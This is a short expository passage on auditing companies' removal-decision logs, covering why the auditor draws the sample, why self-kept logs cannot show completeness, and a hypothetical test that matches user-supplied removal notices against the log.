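The auditor must also draw the sample, because a company that draws its own can leave out embarrassing cases. Even an unaltered log may be incomplete, and Brandes cites research showing that a record written only by the audited party can't establish that nothing is missing. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records kept for accountability.

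An auditor could test for missing records by collecting removal notices directly from users and looking for each one in the company's log. If 1,000 users supplied their notices and 30 of those decisions were missing from the log, the auditor would know it was incomplete, regardless of the company's own figures.
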